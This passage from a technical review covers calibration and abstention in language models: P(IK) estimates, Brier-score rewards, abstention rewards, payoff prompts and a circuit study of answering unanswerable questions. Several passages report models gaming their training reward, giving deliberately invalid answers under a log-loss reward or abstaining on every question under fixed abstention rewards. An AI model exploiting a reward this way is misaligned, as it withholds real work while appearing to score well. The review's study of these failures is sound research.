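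P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the other got right. The second model's corresponding averages were 0.477 and 0.409. Each model's P(IK) therefore contained some information specific to that model, but a difference of about 6 percentage points is small for deciding when to abstain.

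The estimate also depended on information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer, although the training hadn't included such articles.

### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning usually damages calibration, but a developer can add a scoring rule to the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to reason about a question, answer it and then state a confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

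$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The first term is the usual reward for a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the best confidence to state is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has no reason to sacrifice accuracy for calibration. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 0.6, but only 0.27 if it states 0.9. The incentive is the same as in the test with random confidence targets from the previous section, where the expected score is half of this reward plus one half.

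Log loss doesn't work as a replacement for the Brier score. With honest confidence, the expected reward would be $p$ minus the entropy of the outcome, which is −0.19 at $p = 0.5$. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would do better to give one whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for right answers lowers that figure but can't remove the problem, because log loss has no upper limit.

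Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a game in which the model had to guess which of five options would come up next, but could also give an invalid answer. With log loss in the reward, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The problem didn't appear when they trained on ordinary factual questions, and the log-loss version was only slightly less accurate there.

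The main experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that each require facts from two paragraphs. One or both of these paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the training examples to make the answers less certain. The table also gives averages for six sets of questions not used in training.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
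|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's high ECE doesn't contradict the earlier results for base models, because here the model stated its confidence as text after reasoning. After training with a reward for right answers only, the ECE on HotpotQA equalled the error rate and the AUROC was 0.50, so the model stated almost full confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier score to the reward removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point.

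The improvement on unfamiliar questions was smaller, and the average combines errors in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the model was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30. Most of that error must be underconfidence, since overconfidence can contribute no more than the 9% error rate. On SimpleQA the model was right only 12% of the time, so most of its ECE of 0.34 must be overconfidence. A developer who applied one confidence threshold to both would probably withhold too many right answers on CommonsenseQA and release too many wrong ones on SimpleQA.

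The reward mattered more than the request to reason about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The method helped less with Qwen3-8B, whose ECE was 0.36 with the ordinary reward and 0.23 with the Brier score. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

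### Rewards for abstaining

A developer can also reward abstention directly. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they told the model to always answer, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31. They point out that this reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above 0.5. They consider such rewards better suited to developers whose main aim is abstention.

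Fixed rewards can make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, models often learned to abstain on every question. A likely reason is that always abstaining can raise the reward without the model learning which questions it can answer. For example, a model that is right 30% of the time earns −0.4 per question by always answering and 0 by always abstaining. When the reward depended only on whether answers were right, abstention disappeared. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the size of the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations.

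Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with the scoring rule they had used to evaluate their filters. When they only stated the threshold in the prompt, the model gave 45 right and 34 wrong answers per 100 TriviaQA questions. After training with the best of four designs, it gave 22 right and 6 wrong. Training thus removed more wrong answers than right ones, but the model's total score was still lower than that of the corrected P(True) filter, which didn't require training the model. Results also varied too much among the three runs of each design for the researchers to establish which design was best.

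Part of the difficulty comes from the training algorithm, which samples several responses to a question and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. A right answer gets a reward of $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$, a difference of 1 at every threshold. If all the samples are answers, changing $t$ shifts every reward by the same amount and leaves the comparisons unchanged. The model therefore learns nothing about the penalty for errors from a question unless at least one sample abstains. Each run used only 504 questions, so these results don't rule out success with more training.

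### Stating the payoffs in a prompt

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose 1 and abstaining would earn 0.4. They also asked the models to state their confidence and gave them five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess to find out whether it had avoided an error or withheld a right answer.

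The table gives results per 100 questions from PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure subjects. The last three columns follow from the rates that Zong and colleagues report.

| Model | Wrong answers with a plain prompt | Errors avoided with I-CALM | Right answers lost | Wrong answers that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52 | 35 | 9 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
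| Llama 3, 8B | 66 | 50 | 5 | 23 |

Simply telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain was less reliable. GPT-5 mini avoided about 45 errors but lost 26 right answers, and the Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions. Zong and colleagues also ranked answers by the models' stated confidence and withheld the least confident ones, matching the number I-CALM had withheld. This worked slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini and less well for the other two models.

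The models didn't follow the stated payoffs closely. With those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 70%, but GPT-5 mini was right on 65% of the questions it answered. Including the points for abstaining, GPT-5 mini scored about 0.34 points per question, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21, all below the 0.4 they would have scored by never answering.

The same weakness appeared when the scoring was more extreme. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, GPT-5 mini abstained on 47% of the questions it would have got wrong, compared with 48% before. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, it still answered two thirds of the questions it would have got right, although a right answer was worth at most 1 point. A benchmark with stated confidence targets would expose this behaviour, but models may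 need training before they can meet the targets.

### Why models answer unanswerable questions

A model may contain information indicating that it should abstain, yet still answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions were unanswerable from the material provided, such as questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer. The results therefore concern information missing from the material more than gaps in a model's knowledge.

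Before a model wrote anything, the researchers compared the logits of two tokens, the most likely one to begin an answer and the most likely one to begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The higher logit correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

The logits favoured answering for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The difference between the logits still separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models therefore had useful information about which questions were unanswerable, even though they often answered them.

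Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible for answering or abstaining by attaching an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward block, the main components of a Transformer. They trained the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on the rest. They then continued the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. A median of 5.2% of the components had gates that resisted this pressure. Of these, the components that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted in later ones, often too weakly to reverse the decision to answer.

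Strengthening the later components, even by a factor of 1,000, had little effect on how often a model answered unanswerable questions. The researchers had more success with a small classifier that used the activity of both groups of components to decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on the model's logits, and it cut abstentions on answerable questions by a factor of 2.5. The improvement held on benchmarks outside the classifier's training data and in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters.

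### Accuracy and abstention

Larger and more accurate models are often better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. The benefit of filtering by P(True) grew with model size, and Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models within a family were generally better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. But they also cite large evaluations in which the most advanced models failed to abstain reliably, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning consistently fixed this.

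Recent commercial models can be accurate and still almost never abstain unless instructed to. On PopQA with a plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most accurate of the three models, but it abstained on only 0.1% of the questions it would get wrong, compared with about 5% for GPT-5 mini and Llama. With the full I-CALM prompt, those shares rose to 50% for Gemini, 64% for GPT-5 mini and 69% for Llama, so the more accurate a model was, the smaller the share of its errors it withheld. When Zong and colleagues instead withheld answers based on the model's stated confidence, they removed the largest share of errors for GPT-5 mini and the smallest for Gemini.

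Three fairly small models on one test can't establish a general relation, but the earlier SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini supports the same conclusion, because the more accurate model made far more errors. The experiment by Damani and colleagues is better evidence that models can be similarly accurate but differ in how reliable their confidence is, because they trained the same base model with different rewards. The two trained models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on HotpotQA, but only the one with the Brier score in its reward had confidence reliable enough to set a threshold for abstaining.
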